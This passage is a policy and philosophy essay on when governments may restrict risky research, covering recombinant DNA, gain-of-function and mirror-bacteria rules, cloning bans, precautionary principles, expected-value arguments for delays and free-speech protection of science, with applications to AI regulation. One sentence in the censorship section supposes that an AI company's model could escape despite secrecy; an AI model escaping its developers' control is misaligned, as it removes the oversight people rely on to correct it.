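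The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound only laboratories that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s, many of them to extend the rules to industry, but none passed. In July 1976, after Harvard had proposed a new laboratory for this research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The council also appointed a board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city, including private companies.

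The fears receded as evidence accumulated, and the NIH began loosening its guidelines within a few years. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so a local restriction does not have to drive an industry away. It may even have helped, because companies knew what the city would allow. The episode shows that a government can restrict research on thin evidence and relax the rules once it knows more. That was easier in this case because biologists could safely test how well the feared bacteria survived. The episode is weaker evidence that pauses prevent disasters, since the danger turned out to be small.

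### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Its defenders say it helps identify dangerous strains in nature and design vaccines. Critics fear a laboratory doing this work could start a pandemic.

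In January 2012, flu researchers began a voluntary pause of about a year on experiments that might make influenza viruses more dangerous to mammals. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked privately funded researchers to pause too, but did not require them to. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government set up a special review for these projects.

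In May 2025 President Trump signed a much broader order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It defines research as "dangerous" if it could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it evade vaccines or reviving an extinct one. The order required agencies to suspend federal funding for such work in the United States and end funding for it in countries of concern such as China. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, NIH gave the institutions it funds 12 days to search their portfolios for dangerous projects (Elliott, 2025).

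The order also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" research done without federal money, and to propose new legislation if they lacked the authority to carry it out. That deadline passed at the start of November 2025. The policy that followed in July 2026 left the matter to a working group, which will explore "regulatory, legislative or other actions" on privately funded research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

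The new policy strictly limits federally funded research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that projects that might produce one of the listed outcomes need approval from an independent federal review body. This applies if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so the government need not show that it is probable. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. Agencies plan to apply the policy from mid-November 2026.

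A university that takes federal money can't avoid the ban just by finding a private donor, because it must also monitor some research that the government doesn't fund. But the ban doesn't apply to a company that takes no federal money. That company must still follow the rules for anyone who possesses a pathogen on a list of especially dangerous ones, but it could experiment with a virus that isn't on the list.

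This gap is hard to reconcile with the policy's stated reason. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance," and an escaped virus is equally dangerous whoever funded the research. The better explanation is legal convenience, since a president can attach conditions to grants on his own, but a general ban would probably need Congress.

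The danger is more specific than it was for recombinant DNA. Flu has killed millions of people, and laboratory workers have caught the viruses they study. The likelihood that any one experiment would cause a pandemic is still disputed. In ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are so broad that it will impede the country's response to infectious disease. Both sides therefore base their arguments on possible future deaths that neither can count.

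### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists are asking for restrictions on mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth consistently uses one form for its proteins and the other for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the work.

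The scientists reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off the usual defences. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not attack it. If it found enough food it could digest, it might spread through the environment, and nobody could remove it. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

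The predicted route to harm from mirror bacteria is quite detailed, but each step relies on inference, and nobody can test the whole chain without making the organism. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, researchers could begin with weak strains and learn from them. This difference strengthens the argument for acting early, since hardly anyone would lose a career or a company if the work stopped now. The main loss would come from a ban so broad that it also covered mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs.

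The US government has already prohibited the creation of mirror organisms, though here too only in federally supported work. The prohibition appears in a footnote in the July 2026 policy, as the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reports with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026).

### Cloning and embryos

Governments have also restricted research because they thought it wrong in itself. Soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Congress never passed a ban, but more than a dozen states did, and their laws generally apply to privately funded work too. In 2001, Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning in its article on the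 integrity of the person.

Many supporters of bans on human cloning argued that deliberately copying a person violates human dignity because it treats the child as a product, even if the child is healthy. This argument doesn't depend on showing a specific danger. Clinton's bioethics commission also recommended a ban in 1997, but mainly for safety reasons, because most cloned animal embryos died and some of the survivors were deformed. It wanted the ban to expire after a few years so that Congress would have to review the evidence, though someone who objected on grounds of dignity would see no reason for an expiry date.

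Embryo research raises the related question of how far an embryo deserves protection for its own sake. Since 1996 Congress has refused federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but it has not restricted private research. Britain's 1990 law allows embryo research only under licence, whoever funds it, and makes it a crime to keep an embryo growing in the laboratory beyond 14 days, about when the first trace of the future spine appears.

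For 25 years the British 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came close, and researchers soon began asking for a later limit. The limit's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. The bans on cloning babies have also been easy to obey, because few people want a clone and scientists who produced one would probably ruin their reputations.

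### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances into its air to change the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. Violating Florida's law is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. These laws apply to both private companies and universities, and they cover outdoor experiments as well as full programmes, but not computer modelling.

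The sponsors relied partly on precaution. Tennessee's bill correctly stated that the risks of large-scale geoengineering were not well understood. A large programme could change rainfall, and stopping it suddenly would cause rapid warming, but an experiment that releases a few kilograms of particles could not have either effect. The laws also stem partly from distrust, as many of their supporters believe, without good evidence, that aircraft are already spraying the population with chemicals. The Florida and Louisiana bans also cover cloud seeding, an old method of encouraging rain by releasing particles. Its local risks appear modest.

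### What lasted, and what left no record

| Research | Main ground | How specific was the danger? | Did US controls reach private work? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, from 1946 | Security | Very, for weapons; hardly, for civilian power | Yes | Secrecy remains; private firms may own the material |
| Inventions, from 1951 | Security | Agencies judge it in secret | Yes, after a patent application | 6,471 orders in 2024 |
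| Cryptography, from 1977 | Security | Plausible, but the NSA kept the details secret | The NSA tried | Researchers published anyway |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Safety | Slightly | Only through local law | Rules loosened as evidence grew |
| Gain of function, 2014–17 | Safety | Moderately | By request only | Special review replaced the pause |
| Gain of function, from 2025 | Safety and security | Moderately | Mostly no | Private work awaits a proposal |
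| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Irreversible harm | Detailed route, unknown likelihood | No | Too early to tell |
| Reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Dignity and safety | Dignity needs no danger | Only through state law | Bans survive |
| Embryos, from 1996 | Moral status | Moral status needs no danger | Not at federal level | Funding limit survives |
| Solar geoengineering, from 2024 | Precaution and distrust | Slightly, for small experiments | Yes, in a few states | Too early to tell |

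In six of these ten cases the federal government restricted only research that it funded. It imposed binding controls on private research on grounds of national security, but it mostly controlled materials and publication and let the research continue. States and cities have been more willing to pass laws that apply to everyone. Governments have therefore restricted research more often than is usually claimed, but the federal government has very rarely forbidden a private laboratory to investigate something.

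Governments have repeatedly cited security, irreversible harm and moral status as grounds for restricting research, but none of these guarantees that a control will last. The NSA argued for controls on cryptography on security grounds and lost. Nuclear controls lasted because officials could monitor the materials, and the cloning bans lasted because few people wanted to break them.

A list of explicit research bans is also a biased sample, because it misses research slowed by obstacles to deployment. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people declined to pursue despite strong incentives. *What We've Learned So Far from Our Technological Temptations Project* (2023), by Rick Korzekwa, draws lessons from the group's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test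 a vaccine. Korzekwa estimates the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, though he doubts that any one company could have captured most of it. He finds that social norms were often a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable rules backed them up, and that scientists had unusual influence early on. He also argues that obstacles to deployment slow research because technologies don't get cheaper if nobody builds them.

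Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that societies have held back from technologies more often than people think. Technologies that someone decided not to build are easy to overlook, and an idea that a researcher drops after an awkward conversation with a funder leaves no public record. There is a record of Harvard's plan to release a small amount of reflective particles from a balloon. Indigenous groups and environmentalists objected, a test flight in Sweden did not go ahead in 2021, and the university ended the project in 2024, although no government had banned it.

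The missing cases make restraint look rarer than it was, but they weren't necessarily all deliberate. Engineers also abandon projects because they are too expensive or don't work, and may later describe the decision as a matter of conscience. Some apparent restraint may also have been delay, as with the ribbon loom in the Netherlands. So the historical record can show that restraint is possible, but not reliably how often it succeeds.

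## Can a danger that nobody can specify justify coercion?

Past restrictions on research don't show that governments were right to impose them. Mill argued that society may coerce people to prevent harm to others, but an experiment that might go wrong may never harm anyone. A government that stops it certainly limits the researcher's freedom, to protect others from harm that might never have happened. To justify the restriction, it has to explain why risking other people's lives is wrong even if nobody is harmed.

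### Taking chances with other people

Robert Nozick is a useful test case because he defended individual liberty more strictly than almost any other philosopher. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as a boundary around each person and their property, which others may not cross without consent. Nozick asks how likely an action must be to cross that boundary before it violates someone's rights. If any chance were enough, nobody could drive a car without violating rights, because driving always carries some risk of injuring others.

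One possible rule treats a risky act as a rights violation if its expected harm, the harm multiplied by its probability, exceeds a fixed threshold. But people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing a penny violates them, so the threshold could hardly be more than a penny. Cooking dinner might then violate a neighbour's rights, because a one-in-a-million chance of burning down his $300,000 house has an expected cost of 30 cents. Nozick concluded that nobody had yet found a principled way to set the threshold.

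Nozick therefore compared three ways to treat a risky act. A society can prohibit it, allow it if the person pays whoever gets hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed. Paying only the injured is by far the easiest to administer, but it fails if the victim dies or the person responsible can't afford to pay. It also doesn't compensate people for fear. Someone who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, will probably spend the month afraid. If the stranger then breaks someone else's arm, the first person gets nothing for that month. Nozick thought this was a good reason to prohibit such acts.

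Fear is a weak reason to ban research because people also fear things that are safe. Nozick himself suspected that people who grew up among random dangers might learn to tolerate them, which would mean their fear depends more on upbringing than on the danger.

A ban on a risky activity can burden people who might never have caused harm, such as a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. Nozick argued that the people made safer by such a rule should compensate that person for the disadvantage, for instance by covering taxi fares. But he thought neighbours owed nothing to a factory owner whom they stopped from using an efficient but very risky process. The person with epilepsy cannot do something that almost everyone does, whereas the owner loses only his most profitable option and can still earn a living from others. By this reasoning, a government could stop an AI company from training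 its next model without paying for the lost profits, as long as the company could still sell safer products. But it might owe compensation to an engineer who had no other way to earn a living.

So even a strict libertarian can accept coercion before any harm occurs. But Nozick assumed that the factory's process was very risky, and his argument doesn't cover a process whose risk nobody can estimate. His chapter on risk is also part of a larger attempt to show that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that this attempt fails at every step. If Warren is right, the neighbours may still have a complaint against the factory, but Nozick hasn't shown that a state may enforce it.

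In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others unless something overrides that right. This puts the burden of justification on the person who creates the risk. Hansson describes an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. It holds, and nobody gets hurt. If only the outcome mattered, she would have made the right decision, but most people would say she did wrong.

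Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. Hansson objects that this ignores who bears the risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because placing nearly the whole danger on one man would be unfair.

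Hansson proposes that people may endanger someone only if she benefits overall from the way her society shares out risks and gets a fair share of the benefits. Road traffic can pass this test, since the people whom drivers endanger may also drive. Making a flu virus more contagious in a laboratory is harder to justify, because it exposes people on every continent to risk, including many who would be among the last to get any vaccine the research produced.

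Hansson's rule gives the exposed person a claim even if nothing goes wrong. But nobody can tell whether she benefits on balance without a rough idea of how large the risk is, which an unspecified risk doesn't allow. If that doubt always counted against the researcher, the rule would have stopped much valuable work. X-rays injured and killed some of the people who first worked with them, and nobody in 1895 could have shown that they would save far more people.

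### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle addresses the same doubt in public policy. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with the stronger Wingspread statement of 1998, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

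Hardly anyone rejects the weak form of the precautionary principle, but it decides very little. It only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. An official still needs some estimate of the danger to work out which measures are worth their cost. The European Union has gone beyond the weak form in some of its laws.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the strong form "literally paralyzing", because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose a company wants to train an AI model that designs drugs. The principle forbids training the model, because it might help someone design a poison. But the principle also forbids a ban, because patients whom the drugs would have saved might die. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong form also isn't limited to serious or irreversible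 damage, which makes the problem worse because almost everything threatens some damage.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a rule about who has to prove safety. He argues that it requires firms to research the risks of what they make. On this reading, the principle applies to the company that wants to introduce a hazard and not to the agency that asks it to wait, so it doesn't paralyse the agency. Drug regulation already works this way. This approach does favour old dangers over new ones, because the burden of proof falls on a new drug and not on the disease it would treat.

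The burden of proof is much heavier when the risk is unspecified. A drug company knows roughly which trials it must run and what would count as passing. An AI developer can't design a test to prove that a model poses no unforeseen danger, so requiring that proof amounts to a ban. A regulator could avoid this by naming the tests in advance, but then it would be regulating only the dangers it could specify.

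Other philosophers and lawyers have tried to limit the principle to cases where it gives a clear answer. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defended preparing for the worst case under three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must carry outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcome must be realistic, which rules out scenarios such as an alien invasion.

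Mirror bacteria meet these conditions well. Nobody knows the probability of disaster, the feared outcome is terrible, and hardly anyone would lose much if the organisms were never made. Advanced AI is a harder case because its developers promise new medicines and great wealth, and someone dying of an incurable disease may care very much about those gains. If stopping could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as a hostile government building the technology first, Gardiner's conditions no longer favour either choice.

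Sunstein later offered a narrower principle of his own in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argued that governments should take special care to avoid catastrophes even when they can't reliably estimate the probability, provided they also count the costs and dangers of the precautions. For irreversible harm, he compared a precaution to a financial option, which people buy to keep a choice open until they know more.

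### What a delay is worth

A delay in research is an option of this kind, and a little arithmetic can show when it is worth buying. Suppose a delay costs C. The research might cause an irreversible loss L, and the probability that it would is p. If the danger is real, the delay has a chance q of revealing it in time for someone to avert it. The delay then prevents an expected loss of p × q × L, so it pays on average if

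p × q × L > C

Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 unit, the danger could cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the delay gives a 20% chance of discovering the danger in time. The delay breaks even if the probability that the danger is real is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. Compared with the 1 unit lost to the delay, the expected loss prevented is 0.02 units if the true probability is 0.01%, and 20 units if it is 10%.

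Estimates of the extinction risk from AI differ by about this much. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) cites a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, while the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38%. The break-even point lies between these two figures.

An official might average the two estimates of the risk, 0.01% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, and at that risk the delay would prevent about ten times as much expected loss as it causes. The geometric average, which people often use for numbers of very different sizes, is about 0.3%, and at that risk the delay would cause more expected loss than it prevents. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The ordinary average is still the right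 one here, because the expected loss rises in proportion to p, but it depends almost entirely on the pessimist's estimate. The delay is worthwhile on this calculation as long as the official thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the pessimist is right and the optimist wrong. Averaging therefore leaves the original disagreement about how far to trust the pessimist unresolved.

The other numbers are no more certain. Nobody knows how likely a delay is to reveal an unspecified danger. If the chance is 0.2% instead of 20%, the delay is worthwhile only if disaster is more likely than not. The delay could also raise the chance of the same loss, perhaps because a more reckless rival catches up. An increase of two percentage points would cancel the whole benefit, even on the pessimist's estimate.

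The size of the loss is just as disputable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live. Raising L from a thousand to a trillion lowers the break-even probability to one in 200 billion, so almost any fear justifies a delay. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God.

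A delay that reveals nothing may not settle the argument. Suppose the pessimist initially puts the risk at 10%, and each delay has a 20% chance of exposing the danger if it is real. After one uneventful delay he still puts the risk at about 8%, and by the same calculation he would support fourteen delays in a row before opposing another. A series of short pauses could therefore amount to a ban that nobody voted for.

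Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities and harms, a government might not be obliged to act on the expected value. Hansson notes that expected values work well for road safety, where a rule that lowers the expected toll from 400 deaths a year to 300 will save about 100 people a year. Chance variations average out over thousands of accidents, but not over a catastrophe that happens once. A cautious government might, without making any mistake in arithmetic, give up more to avoid that catastrophe than its expected value would justify.

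### Probabilities that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use such probabilities in their calculations at all. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A person may act on a hunch in her own life, but a government that coerces people owes them an explanation they could accept, especially if it burdens them more than others.

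They see three ways to support a probability. An insurer uses past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and use theory to calculate how often a large one should occur. There are no past cases similar to extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, which leaves the third way, personal judgement, and a sceptic has no particular reason to share that judgement.

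A good record on other questions wouldn't prove that a forecaster can judge rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

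They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and think governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates. They would support policies that would do some good even if the risk proved negligible. Their objection doesn't depend on the risk being small. The same principle would protect a laboratory from a majority who wanted to close it because of a prophecy, and most people would want that protection for their own work.

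But a government that lets the research proceed also imposes a disputed estimate of the danger on people. If a company goes ahead because its managers think the danger is 0.01%, everyone else has to live with that estimate. Someone who reasonably puts the danger at 10% can reject the managers' decision for the same reason that they can reject a ban based on her estimate.

A liberal could correctly answer that state coercion needs more justification than private conduct, because the state can imprison people. But the company also relies on the state. The government enforces its contracts and limits what its investors can lose, and the police would remove any neighbours who tried to stop the experiment themselves. People also can't escape a global catastrophe by moving elsewhere.

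A more serious problem is that this reply could justify banning almost anything. In 2008 a few people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. The plaintiffs had not consented to the risk, but a reasonable person could not easily have kept their fear after hearing the evidence. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor therefore works only for fears that survive such scrutiny.

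With that limit, the reply defeats the assumption that research needs no justification, but it doesn't show that a ban is justified. If each side can reasonably reject the other's gamble, the best candidates are measures that place little burden on the doubters, such as reporting and safety tests. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept many of these. A long ban is harder to defend to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and supporting that claim would require an estimate of the kind they say nobody can make.

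### Censoring dangerous findings

In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, the philosophers Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) appeal to what reasonable people could accept to argue that governments may sometimes censor dual-use research, which can serve both very good and very harmful ends. They don't trust scientists and journals to decide alone, because the risk may depend on classified information that scientists can't see, and because scientists' careers depend on publishing. In 2005 a US biosecurity board approved a paper on how researchers had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, which killed at least 50 million people. The editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

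Evans and colleagues also worry about the censor. Because the public will blame an official for a disaster she failed to prevent but rarely thank her for a cure she allowed, she has a reason to exaggerate dangers. Researchers who can't predict her decisions may also avoid harmless projects. Evans and colleagues want the regulator to be independent of politicians and research funders. They want the most intrusive restrictions to meet the hardest test, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling interest, be narrowly drawn and limit research no more than necessary.

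One way to decide which dangers count is to use an argument that T. M. Scanlon made in 1972. Scanlon argued that a government may ban instructions for making bombs from household goods, but not speeches in favour of revolution, even if the speeches would lead to just as much violence. People who accept a ban on bomb recipes can still make up their own minds about politics, but if they accept a ban on the speeches, they let the government decide which opinions they may hear. By the same reasoning, a government could suppress a recipe for a virus as deadly as smallpox, but not inconvenient data on climate change, such as the data that officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress in 2003.

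Censorship can also be temporary. Researchers who found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin agreed to withhold its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. They published the sequence in 2015, after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

The argument for censorship is persuasive for bomb recipes and deadly viruses because nearly everyone can see how someone might misuse them. Evans and colleagues rely on this agreement, since their test permits restrictions aimed at risks that all reasonable people recognise as serious. When the risk is unspecified, people disagree about whether there is any danger at all, so the test does not clearly permit censorship. Secrecy also does not prevent accidents inside the laboratory. An AI company that keeps its methods secret already meets the censor's main demand, but its model could still escape.

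### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for worrying about dangerous inventions in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't see a ball's colour before drawing it and can't put one back.

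Nick Bostrom calls a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it a "black ball". Nuclear weapons could have been one, but they require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have built one in a kitchen from ordinary materials. Police can't watch every kitchen, and among billions of people a few would want to destroy a city. His hypothesis, which he didn't claim to have proved, is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

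The hypothesis is appealing as an argument about unspecified risk because it doesn't require anyone to name the dangerous invention. For the same reason, it gives a government little help in choosing what to restrict. The invention could come from chemistry, biology or a field that doesn't exist yet, and Bostrom thought that stopping all technological development was neither realistic nor desirable.

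Bostrom explored a system in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for signs of forbidden work, and officials would intervene when it found any. This might stop someone from building a weapon in a kitchen, but it could also stop anyone from organising an opposition party. If a tyrant took control of the system, people might never be able to remove him, which would also be an irreversible loss. Bostrom acknowledged this danger. Critics can fairly say that he would accept a severe and certain loss of privacy, and a real chance of permanent tyranny, to prevent a disaster that may never come.

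This objection is much weaker against controls on research that needs huge facilities. A government can inspect a few dozen data centres without putting anyone under surveillance. If a dangerous technology will eventually become cheap enough to make at home, restricting it early may avoid the need to watch everyone later. That argument depends on the early restriction working and on somebody recognising the danger while the technology is still expensive.

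### Power and consent

Research might be objectionable even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose a company builds an AI system that lets it outbid, outplan and outlobby everybody else. The company might use this power kindly, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, just as a slave with a gentle master is still a slave. American competition law is partly rooted in a similar concern. In 1890 Senator John Sherman defended his antitrust bill by comparing a monopolist to a king.

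People who object to this kind of power don't have to estimate the chance of extinction, but they do have to predict that the research will produce such power. That prediction could be wrong, because competitors may catch up, as they often have. Governments can also break up a company or force it to share access, which is less restrictive than banning the research. They would need to act before the company gains this power only if its lead might become too great for any government to challenge.

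Restrictions can also concentrate power. A licensing agency decides who may compete, and firms that already have licences may be glad when newcomers are refused. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, created a government monopoly on plutonium. If a state stopped private AI research but continued its own, people who fear concentrated power would have more reason to worry.

A different objection is that the people at risk haven't consented. A doctor needs a volunteer's consent before testing a drug on her, and an experiment that could kill everyone is in some sense an experiment on everyone. But Hansson points out that requiring actual consent would give each person a veto over almost everything. You could forbid your neighbour to drive or to heat his house with coal. Nozick noted that finding and asking all the possible victims may also cost more than the activity is worth. Asking what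 people would agree to in fair conditions doesn't solve the veto problem, because reasonable people differ in how much risk they would take.

A representative body can consent to a risk on people's behalf. The board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something like this when it accepted recombinant DNA research, and the city's residents were also the people most likely to catch anything that escaped. With a global risk, no body represents everyone exposed. A national legislature that allows a dangerous experiment risks the lives of foreigners who had no vote. If it forbids the experiment, those foreigners avoid the risk but lose the benefits, which may be the greater loss for a patient waiting for a cure.

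## Does the law protect research as a freedom?

The US Constitution does not list a right to do research. It mentions science only where it lets Congress grant patents and copyrights. A researcher who sues to overturn a restriction therefore has to show that it violates a more general right, usually the First Amendment right to free speech.

### Three tests for a law

American judges do not examine every law equally closely. They choose among three tests, and the choice often decides the case.

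Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard. A law passes if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it, even one that no legislator had in mind. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the rule might often be needless and wasteful, but they reasoned that legislators could have believed it would lead more people to have their eyes examined.

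Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important aim, and the law must advance that aim without restricting much more than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government must prove that its aim is compelling and that the law is narrowly tailored, which usually means that no milder measure would work. Adam Winkler's *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006) found that about 30% of laws survived strict scrutiny in federal decisions from 1990 to 2003.

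Suppose a state bans private laboratories from making bird flu more contagious. Under rational-basis review, the state wins by pointing out that a virus might escape. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the ban protects public health better than no ban would, which is still fairly easy. Under strict scrutiny, it must also explain why better containment or a licence would not be enough. This is especially hard when the risk is unspecified, because the state can't show that a milder measure would fail without describing the danger it is meant to prevent.

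Courts normally apply rational-basis review to laws about business and health. A company that wants more protection for its experiments has to persuade the court that the law restricts more than business activity.

### Publishing and experimenting

Publishing results is speech, so a law that forbids a scientific paper because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, just as a law against a political pamphlet would. But growing a virus or running a reactor is mostly conduct, which the government routinely regulates.

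McDonald (2005) concludes in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research* that the First Amendment contains no right to research as such. He starts from the constitutional text and what the founding generation meant by it, and treats research as a process of gathering, analysing and spreading information. The words "speech" and "press" cover the parts of this process in which scientists communicate, but they do not directly cover a typical experiment. A rule about experiments can still restrict speech indirectly, because a scientist who can't run an experiment has no results to report, and judges sometimes review such side effects. McDonald also considers American tradition, and finds that Americans have respected free inquiry for much of the past century, but not so deeply that courts should create a special right for it.

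Other scholars, including John Robertson in the 1970s, argued that research deserves protection because nobody can publish findings without first making them. But almost anything can be a precondition of speech. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a man who wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there argued that the government's travel ban violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because a clever lawyer could describe nearly any restriction on action as a restriction on information.

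The Supreme Court also gave scientists some encouragement in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it described creating information, as well as spreading it, as speech. But that case concerned drug companies' use of pharmacy records for marketing, not experiments, and the Court has not recognised a general right to experiment.

Scientists have sometimes won on other grounds. Between 1986 and 2000, federal courts struck down laws in Louisiana, Illinois, Utah and Arizona that restricted experiments on fetuses or fetal tissue, mainly because the laws were too vague. A doctor trying a new procedure could not tell whether she was treating a patient or committing a crime. A legislature can fix this by writing a clearer law, so these cases give researchers little protection against a clearly worded ban. They matter more for new technologies, which legislators often struggle to define.

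### Ram's case for protecting knowledge

Ram (2017) argues in *Science as Speech* that if the law protects speech but not conduct, a government that may not censor a finding could still forbid the experiment that would produce it, and so keep the public ignorant without censoring anyone. For example, a state that wanted voters to believe that carrying guns openly saves lives couldn't ban a study showing the opposite, but it could ban the research needed to write one.

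She argues that people produce knowledge mainly through philosophy, art and science, and that the First Amendment already protects the first two. She thinks it should protect science too because, under all the main theories of free speech, the state should not decide what people can know. McDonald gives more weight to the words of the Constitution, so he reaches a narrower conclusion from many of the same cases.

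Ram adapts a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) rather than applying strict scrutiny to every laboratory rule. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The justices accepted that burning the card expressed an opinion, but found that the government had an important interest in keeping the draft system running, unrelated to silencing him. For research, Ram would have judges presume a restriction invalid if officials want to stop people from finding something out, and valid if officials want to prevent harm from the experiment itself.

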